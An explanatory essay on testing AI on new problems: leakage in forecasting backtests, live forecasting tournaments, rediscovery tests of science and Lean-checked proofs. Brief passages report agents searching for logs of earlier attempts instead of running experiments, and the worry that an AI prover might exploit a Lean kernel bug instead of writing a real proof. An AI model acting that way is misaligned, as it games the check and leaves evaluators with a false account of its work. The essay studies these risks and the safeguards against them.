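Text presents a further difficulty because a question can be new without looking unusual. It is easy to find three whole numbers whose cubes add up to 29, such as 3, 1 and 1. Mathematicians did not find three for 33 until 2019, and the solution uses 16-digit numbers. A detector that compared the wording of the two questions would rate them almost identical.

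## AI forecasters tested on past events

Weather services find out within days whether a forecast was right, but someone who asks a language model whether a government will fall or a company will go public may have to wait months or years. If developers tested a model by waiting for such outcomes, they would probably have replaced it by the time they could score it. So researchers usually run a backtest, in which a system predicts past events as if it did not know the outcomes, and they get a score the same day. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that backtests also give the system many ways to learn the answers.

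To build a backtest, researchers pick a past date and collect questions that people could have asked then and that have since resolved. They choose a model whose knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data should end, falls before the events. Forecasters need recent news, so the researchers provide a search engine restricted to pages from before the chosen date. The model gives each question a probability p, and the researchers compute the Brier score, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

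Information about the answer can leak to the system under test through the questions, the search engine or the model's memory.

### Questions that give away their answers

Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. Her death in 2022 settled the question, so a researcher building a backtest in 2025 might include it. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so the question could only have resolved as "no" by 2025. A model that knows when the test is taking place can work this out without knowing anything about her health.

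Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. In one published set of forecasting questions, at least 3.8% had resolved early in this way and could be answered without forecasting. In another set, at least 10% were trivial for a model given the date by which they had resolved.

The problem is worse when researchers write the questions afterwards from news reports. One question in such a dataset asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are, like this one, too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, though they admit that the judgement is subjective. Even weak classifiers could get more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions right by exploiting shortcuts in the wording.

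Questions generated from news reports also miss some surprises that a forecaster should be tested on. If a company closes in early 2025, journalists soon stop writing about it, so nobody generates a question about its revenue that autumn, which would have been zero.

Researchers can avoid the Queen Elizabeth problem by using only questions that could have resolved by the test date whatever the answer. This rule excludes most long-range questions, so a backtest that follows it mostly measures short-range forecasting.

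### Search results from the future

A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, opened in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched for pages from before the opening date. One result was an article from 2016. Its main text contained nothing newer, but a snippet in the page's list of related articles described a launch in December 2023, which would have given the answer to a model that read the whole page.

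Their audit, published in February 2026, measured how often this happens. They took resolved questions from Metaculus, ran 10 to 20 searches for each, and had a language model grade every page for later information:

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages retrieved | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page containing a major clue | 71.0% | 81.2% |
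| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

About 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained leaked information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025, probably because site owners had more time to update the older pages.

El Lahib and colleagues then measured how leaks affected accuracy, using 93 questions from 2025 that each had at least one page revealing the answer. The forecaster, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, had a Brier score of 0.244 without search results and 0.242 with clean pages. Its score improved to 0.108 with pages that contained major clues or the answer itself. Without those leaks, it did barely better than answering 50% every time, so its apparent skill on these questions came mostly from the leaks.

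An ordinary backtest would show a smaller effect, because the researchers chose questions with a known leak and removed the clean pages that would normally appear alongside it. If 41% of questions leaked this badly and the rest were unaffected, the average score would improve by about 0.055. That error is still large, since the scores of leading forecasters differ by much less.

Even if researchers check every page perfectly, search results can leak information about later events, because a present-day search engine ranks the pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic. Researchers could use a simpler or older search engine, though it would probably find worse evidence.

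Careful researchers can remove most of the leakage. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, filtered search results by date, had a language model screen them for leaks, restricted the data tools to earlier dates and blocked the sites that publish the answers. A second model still flagged 1.5% of the results that got through. If each result leaked independently at that rate, a forecaster that read 20 of them would have a 26% chance of seeing at least one leak, though many leaks would be harmless.

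### Remembering the outcome or knowing the period

Developers publish knowledge cutoffs to tell users when a model's information becomes unreliable, not to guarantee that its training data contains nothing later. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 by asking when President Biden had met President Xi that year. The model did not identify a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15. This may have been a lucky guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit.

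Researchers usually check for memorised outcomes by comparing a model's accuracy on events before and after its training cutoff, and they suspect leakage if it does much better on the earlier ones. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, August 2026) showed that this check fails, because models can do better on earlier events without having memorised them. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on events at least 30 days after their cutoffs, which the models could not have memorised, and split each set of questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five were still significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061 Brier points relative to human crowd forecasts.

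A model legitimately knows more about the world just before its cutoff than about the world a year later. It knows who is in office, which bills are pending and which companies are in trouble. Zhang and Stadie call this recency and distinguish it from skill and leakage. FutureSearch, a company that runs its own forecasting benchmark, cautions that a model with a later cutoff may search more effectively because it knows the recent news better, even if it knows none of the outcomes.

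They also prove that backtest scores alone can't distinguish the three. If a model has an average Brier score of 0.10 on events before its cutoff, its honest score could be anywhere from 0.10 to 1, the worst possible score. Asking more questions makes the 0.10 estimate more precise but doesn't narrow that range.

Researchers therefore need something to compare the scores with. One option is the cutoff itself. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually over time, while memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error there suggests leakage. This measures leakage only near the cutoff. To estimate it for the whole backtest, researchers need a second model that has not seen the outcomes but whose honest accuracy would change over time in the same way:

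leakage = (change in the tested model's error) − (change in the clean model's error).

Suppose the tested model's Brier score is 0.12 before its cutoff and 0.19 after it, while the clean model's goes from 0.17 to 0.20 on the same questions. The tested model's error rises by 0.07 and the clean model's by 0.03, so leakage accounts for the remaining 0.04. The tested model's adjusted score before the cutoff is therefore 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16. If the clean model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, this method overstates the leakage.

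Even a vague memory of an outcome can greatly improve a model's score. If a model with no memory of an event would give it a 40% chance, and the event did happen, its Brier score is 0.36. A vague memory that moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, lowers the score to 0.09, removing three quarters of the error.

To test the jump method, Zhang and Stadie planted leaks of known size. They trained two copies of an open model on the same text, plus invented news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. Only the first copy's documents stated the outcomes. The method found a jump at the right date in the first copy and no significant jump in the second. But it estimated the leakage at 0.052 per question, about twice the true average of 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the first copy had also learned to lean towards "no", which worsened its later forecasts.

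In one comparison, none of four leading models showed a significant jump at its own cutoff. In another, against forecasts that older OpenAI models had submitted before the events, GPT-5.5 showed a jump of 0.078. But the second comparison included only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and the first gave a non-significant 0.034 for the same model and date, so the evidence against GPT-5.5 is suggestive at most.

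These results do not produce a corrected ranking. Zhang and Stadie advise against using a jump at the cutoff to correct a whole backtest, and the five models they examined with the second method showed no significant leakage. Their tests of the four leading models could reliably detect only leaks of at least about 0.05 to 0.11. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, published earlier in 2026, the best language model trailed elite human forecasters by 0.017, about a year's progress. Leakage that affects every model equally would not change their order, but an uneven leak too small for these tests to detect could easily reorder the top of a ranking.

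Researchers can also try to stop a model from using what it learned in training about how past events turned out. Zhang and Stadie's *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a system that checks the individual claims in a model's reasoning and blocks those that depend on information from after the forecast date, though the model still contains that information. Training a model only on text from before the events would avoid this, but testing that model would not show how well a current model forecasts.

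### Forecasting events that have not happened

A live test has none of these leaks, because nobody knows the answers yet. AI systems have also done worse in live tests than in backtests. *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, a 2024 report by the Center for AI Safety, relied on a backtest. But in live tournaments on Metaculus, professional forecasters were clearly ahead of the best AI systems in three of the four seasons between mid-2024 and mid-2025. In *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus cites leakage as a reason to distrust backtests that show AI matching human forecasters.

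The gap has since almost closed. Metaculus sets the same new questions for ten of its professionals and for AI "bots", and hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores of the bot team against the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | Bot team's score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
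| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. In August 2026, AI systems also held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.

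The other main live test is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Half of each round's questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and the other half from databases of figures such as share prices and conflict statistics. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters.

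This comparison is weaker than Metaculus's because the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024. The latest models have answered none of the same questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. It acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is reasonable.

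Live tests also can't show whether a forecaster worked out its answer or copied it. On market questions, ForecastBench gives every forecaster a recent market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that submitting this price as the forecast would score 70.93 on the benchmark's index, where always answering 50% scores 50. ForecastBench's own baseline models averaged about 68 with the price and 51.5 without it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to demonstrably beating it, with scores of about 76.6 and 75.6.

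It is sensible to use a market price when one exists. Novel problems usually don't have one, so the score of 51.5 may be more relevant to them, although those baseline models also lacked the search tools that the best systems use.

### What a clean live record covers

The 297 questions that Metaculus scored in spring 2026 all resolved between January and May. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Someone with a similar question about the next few months has good reason to trust a system that did well on these.

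ForecastBench is similarly skewed. Most of its resolved questions have the shortest horizons, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). ForecastBench's developers counted 6,402 questions, half of them from a single database of armed conflicts. Paleka and colleagues found that the benchmark's database questions follow only a few fixed templates. Dominus found that half the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so the market price already implied a nearly certain answer.

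Even several hundred questions may provide less evidence than expected, because one event can decide many of them. Suppose 100 questions all depend on an election with even odds. A cautious system answers 50% to each and scores 0.25. If some of its rivals are certain that one candidate will win and others are certain of the other, one group will have a perfect score and top the ranking. The 3/n rule assumes independent cases, but these 100 questions amount to only one. Testing over several separate periods would show which systems had taken such gambles.

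Forecasters can also build a good record by expecting little to change. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment with planted leaks, 83% of the outcomes were "no". Someone who knew only that figure and answered 17% every time would score 0.14. Metaculus tells its bots to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for most questions, but it is misleading when something unprecedented is about to happen. The weather model trained without strong cyclones made a similar error when it predicted that the strongest storms would weaken.

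Average scores barely register errors about rare events. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening and a forecaster says 0.1%, the forecast is wrong by a factor of ten but adds only

(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081

to the expected Brier score. It would take about 2,000 independent questions of this kind to distinguish that forecaster from an accurate one by their average scores. For an event without precedent, there are no such questions, and forecasters may not even agree on which past events resemble it. Is a new technology that could replace most workers more like electricity, or like nothing so far? A record on quarterly car deliveries does not help anyone choose.

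Human forecasters have the same problem. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to estimate long-term risks to humanity, including from pandemics and nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of their near-term questions had resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. That gives no reason to prefer either group's long-term estimates. If one group had been clearly more accurate, that would have been only slightly more helpful, because predicting the next three years may take different knowledge from predicting the end of the century.

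People can get some evidence about an unprecedented event by dividing it into steps, as engineers do when they test the parts of a missile. Suppose people want to know the chance that a solar storm will leave a continent without power for a year. Astronomers have records of past storms, and engineers can test how much current a transformer withstands. But nobody has a record of how long it takes to replace hundreds of large transformers at once, so an AI forecaster's answer to that part would depend on its reasoning, which people would have to check themselves.

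## Asking AI to rediscover known science

Researchers can hide a scientific discovery from an AI system much as they hide the outcome of an election in a backtest. They give the system what scientists knew before the discovery, ask it the question those scientists faced, and compare its answer with theirs. This looks more like a new problem than an ordinary exam does, because the original scientists had to work without a known answer. However, the testers can reveal parts of the answer without noticing, since they already know it.

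### The Einstein Test

In May 2026 David Benrimoh, David Harel and three colleagues proposed a very demanding version, which they call the Einstein Test. It would work as follows:

1. The developers submit the system's design and training procedure to a testing team.
2. A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough, such as special relativity in 1905. It compiles everything people knew up to that point, removes all later knowledge, and makes sure that the system learns from nothing else.
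3. The testers describe the problems that scientists faced at the time. They try not to single out facts whose importance became clear only afterwards.
4. Experts act as the system's research assistants. If it requests an experiment that people could have done in that period, they supply the data. Otherwise they tell it that the experiment is not feasible, and it may design another, which they must then have someone carry out.
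5. The run ends when the system announces a solution or gives up. It passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

Benrimoh, Harel and their colleagues don't specify how many breakthroughs a system must reproduce. They also describe a second test, in which a system is given all present knowledge and looks for something new. They suggest that passing the historical test could indicate that a system will pass the second, because the past is the best predictor of the future. That inference is reasonable for a driverless car on a familiar street, but in science it holds only if the next breakthrough is hard in the same way as the old ones, which the historical test can't establish.

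Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes a simpler version of this test. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would train a system only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, he would consider it artificial general intelligence. But a system trained on everything up to 1911 could read Einstein's central idea, that acceleration mimics gravity. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, dates the idea to 1907, and Einstein published it soon afterwards.

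### Models trained only on old text

Both tests need a capable model that doesn't already know the answer. Telling a current model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove what it learned later, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes erasing a result from a model, along with whatever would reveal it, and then checking whether the model can derive it again. This might work for an isolated theorem, but general relativity would be much harder to erase because it comes up in so many contexts, from satellite navigation to films.

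Several groups have instead trained models from scratch on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931. Nobody programmed computers in 1930, so they tested whether the model could learn to do it from examples. They showed it a few Python functions and gave it 100 attempts at each new problem. It did far worse than models trained on the web, and its correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, they showed it a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

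They also measured how improbable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were under Talkie, in bits per byte. If the model gives a 100-byte sentence a probability of 1 in 2^100, the sentence scores one bit per byte, and less probable sentences of the same length score higher. Scores rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This suggests the cutoff mostly worked, though some of the rise may come from unfamiliar words rather than unfamiliar events.

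Some later information got past the cutoff. When someone asked who was president of the United States in 1936, Talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed some of his laws. It had also picked up information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Such facts can get in through books catalogued with the wrong date, or through modern introductions and footnotes to old ones. Levine and his co-authors then used two current Claude models to teach Talkie to hold a conversation, and they accept that this inevitably made its behaviour more modern. For example, an earlier version answered in listicles after this training.

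Michael Hla used an earlier cutoff for GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters whose training text should predate both quantum theory and relativity. According to one of its model cards, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version includes some later data, so Hla also trained a stricter one. He then trained the stricter version on pre-1900 physics texts and, in a final stage, rewarded it for discovery. The judge must be able to recognise a discovery to reward it, so this stage could reveal the answer to the model.

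Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, compared these models with their own, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. They asked each model about 1,744 historical events and counted an answer as correct if it contained accurate information beyond the wording of the question:

| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff that it knew | Events after the cutoff that it knew |
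|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, first version | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| TypewriterLM, second version | 1913 | 20.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The low figures in the last column may understate leakage because, as Luo and colleagues note, a model that recalls little overall will also recall little of what leaked. A rough correction assumes that each model recalls leaked events as readily as events it was supposed to learn, and divides the last column by the one before it. This gives leaked shares of 1.7% for Talkie, 1.5% for GPT-1900, and 1.5% or 3% for the two versions of TypewriterLM, so none is clearly cleaner than the others. The true shares are probably higher, because a leaked event appears in few documents and is harder to memorise.

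Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals. The library catalogue listed each journal under the year it began, so volumes from decades later passed the filter. For a test on relativity, a single physics journal misdated this way could matter more than hundreds of leaked election results.

The models are also weak. On easy multiple-choice questions in school science, where guessing would score about 25%, GPT-1900 scored 36.7%, TypewriterLM 43.3% and Talkie 55.8%. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 77.4%. If a model that struggles with school science fails to discover relativity, that is little evidence about what the leading systems can do. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.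 They will also need text in other languages, since Einstein published his theory in German.

### A discovery that nobody had published

Testers can use a current model if they ask about an unpublished discovery. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had made one while studying pieces of DNA that live in bacteria and exploit phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The university's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* explains that these elements build their own shells and attach tails taken from phages, which get the elements' DNA into new cells. The team had wondered how the same elements came to be in different species of bacteria. Its experiments showed that they can use tails from different phages, and so enter different hosts.

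Before publishing their finding, the researchers put the question to Google's AI co-scientist, a group of AI agents built on the company's Gemini model. Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* reports that one of its suggestions matched their finding. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) explain that this design avoids a long wait, because scientists may need decades to validate a new hypothesis from an AI system and the researchers had already done the experiments.

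Critics replied that the answer was not really hidden. ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025) relays the writer David Gerard's charge that the system had received a 2023 paper by Penadés's team containing a version of the hypothesis. That paper did report that the elements steal phage tails, but the team then thought the elements could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. It later discovered that they can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés has agreed that all the pieces were already published, and he credits the system with putting them together.

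As Gerard says, the system started close to the answer, but so did the team that published the 2023 paper, and they did not see the next step at once. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that many discoveries join existing facts in a way nobody had recognised. It is unclear how the system got past the restriction that had held the team back. It may have worked out that the restriction was unnecessary, or overlooked it. Only the first would be a reason to trust the system on another problem, and the hypothesis alone doesn't show which happened.

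The system also had access to web search and to "private documents submitted manually", according to Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. Outsiders would need to see those documents to judge how much they narrowed the search. The test covered only one question, and one success in one trial is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 95%.

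*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) reports a larger test with three recent machine-learning papers. Du and Chung split each paper's main results into 10 to 12 findings, then gave a team of six AI agents the research question and experimental setup, without internet access. Their system, Station, recovered 62.7% of the findings on average. It did best, at 75.8%, on a paper from a 2025 conference, which the models might have read in training. But a rival system running on the same models recovered at most 19.2% of that paper's findings, so memory alone does not explain the result. Station's agents tended to miss the deeper explanations. For example, they located the plans inside a game-playing network but did not discover that the network plans forwards and backwards at once.

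### Universes with invented rules

The surest way to rule out the possibility that an AI is remembering an answer is to test it on invented science. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, built five simulated worlds for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has about five rules, which differ from Earth's, and three to six simulated instruments. Rowstron and Chadha keep the rules secret so that future models can't learn them in training.

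Their AI scientist, Albert, divides the work among several agents. One makes the first observations. A "theorist" then proposes competing hypotheses, a "director" chooses which to test, and a "technician" runs the experiment. They repeat this until the director judges the theory complete or 24 hours have passed. Language models then count how many of the rules Albert has found, and people have checked many of the counts.

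With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Albert found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal relationships. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every causal relationship but only two of the chemistry rules. In the other three worlds, neither model found more than three of the five rules, and some rules were not found by any model. GPT-5.5 therefore found at most about 18 of the 25 or so rules. Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months. These results are better evidence of scientific reasoning than any from the old-text models, because Albert had to find the rules by experiment.

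The scoring is generous, though. Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times in each world and kept the best result. A model with a 40% chance of finding all the rules in one run would have a 78% chance of finding them all in at least one of three. A scientist with three rival theories of a real system has no answer key to show which is best. Rowstron and Chadha also did not deduct points for false rules, so a theory with three true rules and two invented ones scored the same as one with just the three true rules.

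Leakage was a problem even here. In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing their own experiments, until Rowstron and Chadha blocked access to them. The agency's web edition of *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) raises the subtler worry that rules written with the help of AI models may be easy for AI models to guess.

### What hindsight gives away

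Everyone who sets a rediscovery test knows that the problem has a solution. ARIA's worlds are also fully observable, and a handful of rules explains everything in them. Scientists working on an unsolved problem don't know whether their instruments can detect the cause or whether a simple theory exists. They have to decide when to give up, and a problem known to be solvable doesn't test that decision.

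The wording of the question can also reveal which facts matter. Benrimoh, Harel and their colleagues warn about this, but one of their own examples has the same problem. For special relativity, they suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. By Zahavy's account, Einstein introduced that concept himself in 1905, so the question contains part of the answer. Du and Chung gave their agents similar help when they asked whether a language model's outputs have "low-rank structure", meaning that a few underlying patterns account for most of them. That told the agents what to look for. They recovered 70.4% of the findings on that task, compared with 41.9% on a more open question about how a type of neural network represents time. The wording may not be the only reason for the difference, because the agents also had to train their own networks for the second task.

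Testers introduce a third kind of hindsight when they choose discoveries that succeeded. In the 1840s Urbain Le Verrier explained an oddity in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, but nobody found the planet, and general relativity turned out to be the right explanation. A test made up of scientific revolutions would reward a system that always calls for a new theory. Suppose that only 10 of 1,000 puzzling observations need a new theory, and that a system proposes one for 9 of those 10 and for 30% of the rest. It would score 90% on the revolutions, but only 9 of its 306 new theories, or about 3%, would be right. To measure how often a system wrongly proposes a new theory, testers would have to include puzzles that turned out to be caused by faulty measurements or unseen planets.

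Grading against the historical answer can also penalize a system for a valid solution that differs from it. *AInstein* (2025) therefore scores separately whether a proposed solution addresses a research problem and whether it matches the published solution. People who want help with a novel problem care only whether the solution addresses it, but a match with a published solution is much easier to check.

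### Can a language model make the leap?

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that language models would fail a fair version of the test. In his view, Einstein could not have reached general relativity by induction, which finds general rules in many observations, because Newton's theory fitted almost every measurement. Experiments had shown that objects of different mass fall at the same rate to within about one part in a billion, and Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly. Einstein could not have deduced his principles either, because deduction only works out what follows from principles already given. He needed abduction, the invention of an explanation. Einstein imagined a person falling from a roof who feels no gravity. Zahavy thinks this step depended on a physical sense of falling that language models lack, and he calls them "structurally incapable" of it.

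Zahavy concedes that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's principles, and that a model might notice the conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at a distance, and the field theories of electromagnetism. A system that can spot this conflict and work out the consequences of any proposed principle could try many principles and keep those that resolve it. Zahavy shows that Einstein worked differently, but not that such a search must fail.

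Albert's results also count against the strong form of Zahavy's claim, because Albert has no body and still arrived at rules that contradict those of the real world. Zahavy could fairly reply that Albert's instruments produced plenty of surprising data, whereas Einstein had hardly any. AI systems have also settled open conjectures in mathematics, but Zahavy limits his argument to the physical sciences.

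A weaker claim has held up better. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, see no fundamental limit on AI creativity and cite the mathematical results as evidence. Yet in July 2026 they knew of no AI system that had successfully used a new principle or invented a new mathematical framework in physics. They think AI lacks the skill of judging which questions are worth years of work. Similarly, in *EurekaBench* (2026), AI agents predicted experimental results more accurately than human scientists but derived far less insight from them. Rediscovery tests hardly measure skill at choosing questions, because the testers have already chosen the question.

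Shalyt and colleagues nevertheless support using both simulated worlds and the 1911 test. If a system passed these tests but found nothing comparable in real physics, they would suspect that the remaining theories are too complex or too hard to test. Another possible explanation is that hindsight made the tests too easy.

Testing AI on a question that is still open avoids most of these problems. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends that researchers record the question, the available information, the system's configuration and any human help before anyone knows the result. Independent experiments or proofs should then settle whether the answer is right. Du and Chung tried two tasks with no paper to match. One concerned how a language model can pass on a trait, such as a preference, to another model through unrelated data. Their agents reported findings close to those in papers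 that appeared after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and proposed a new explanation for why the transfer sometimes fails. But Du and Chung ran each task only once and picked out the promising findings by hand, so they can't say how often such a finding is wrong.

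## Open mathematical problems, where the answer itself can be checked

The three integers whose cubes add up to 33 were hard to find, but anyone with a computer can now check them by cubing them and adding the results, whatever the finder's record. People study an adviser's record because they can't check the advice itself. When they can check it, they can trust an answer that passes, even from an adviser who has been wrong every time before.

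Most open problems in mathematics require a proof rather than a few numbers. Referees can spend months on a long proof and still miss a mistake. Mathematicians have therefore turned to proof assistants, programs that check every step against the basic rules of logic. The most popular is Lean.

### How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, uses a small theorem to introduce it: if n is odd, so is n × n. The author of a Lean proof first has to define "odd". A number n is odd if there is a whole number k such that n = 2k + 1. The proof must then produce a number that makes n × n fit the same definition. Since

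n² = (2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1,

that number is 2k² + 2k. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from a definition, a rule of logic or a theorem it has already accepted. If the proof had offered 2k² + k instead, the two sides would not match and the kernel would reject it.

The kernel only has to check a proof, not find one, so it can be far simpler than the AI system or mathematician that wrote the proof. It also applies the same rules to every author. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues worked through a proof that about a hundred mathematicians had published over several decades. The team found a problem in one of the published arguments and had to take another route.

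Formal proofs used to be too laborious for most research. People needed about 20 work-years to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean.

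### Can the checker be wrong?

In July 2026 Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. The independent checker nanoda accepted it too, because the copy in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug. De Moura (2026) writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after the bug was reported.

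Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past the main kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system had since found further mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, had caught all of them.

Until 2026, trust in the kernel rested largely on its record of years of use with very few serious bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that AI models then became very good at finding such bugs, and some people wondered whether an AI might exploit one instead of writing the proof it had been asked for. Breitner has not seen an AI do this without being told to. But the old record came from users who mostly weren't looking for bugs, so it was weak evidence that the kernel would be reliable with a prover that might be looking for them.

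Breitner responded by replacing the record with a proof. Under his supervision, Anthropic's Claude wrote a new checker, con-leche, and proved that it can't accept a contradiction. Relying on that proof still means trusting the official kernel, which checked it, and assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could also have a bug, so De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, recommends also running a version in a second programming language, since the same bug is unlikely to be in both. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

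### Two results from autumn 2026

The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus. When a circular ripple, a metre in radius and a millimetre thick, closes in on its centre, its energy becomes thousands of times more concentrated, but the ripple crosses the central spot in about a thousandth of the time it took to get there. Many ripples could focus at different places and moments, and the conjecture limits how much focusing any combination of them can produce when averaged over time.

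OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in every dimension. A Chinese news report on OpenAI's announcement, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), dates the proof to October 18 and its Lean version to the next day. Mathematicians had previously proved only the two-dimensional case, in 2019. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction, and Stein's restriction conjecture, another central problem about waves.

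OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers on October 6. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. Three of the others were retracted because of a sign error. A reader could use the model's record to estimate the odds that an unchecked paper is sound, but not to identify which papers have the sign error. The Lean version of the local smoothing proof settles whether that particular proof is correct.

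A proof can also refute a long-accepted hypothesis. For about thirty years, computer scientists widely believed the exponential time hypothesis, and hundreds of papers assumed it. Roughly, the hypothesis is that every method for solving a certain kind of logic puzzle has a running time that grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. In the same announcement, OpenAI published a Lean-checked proof that the hypothesis is false.

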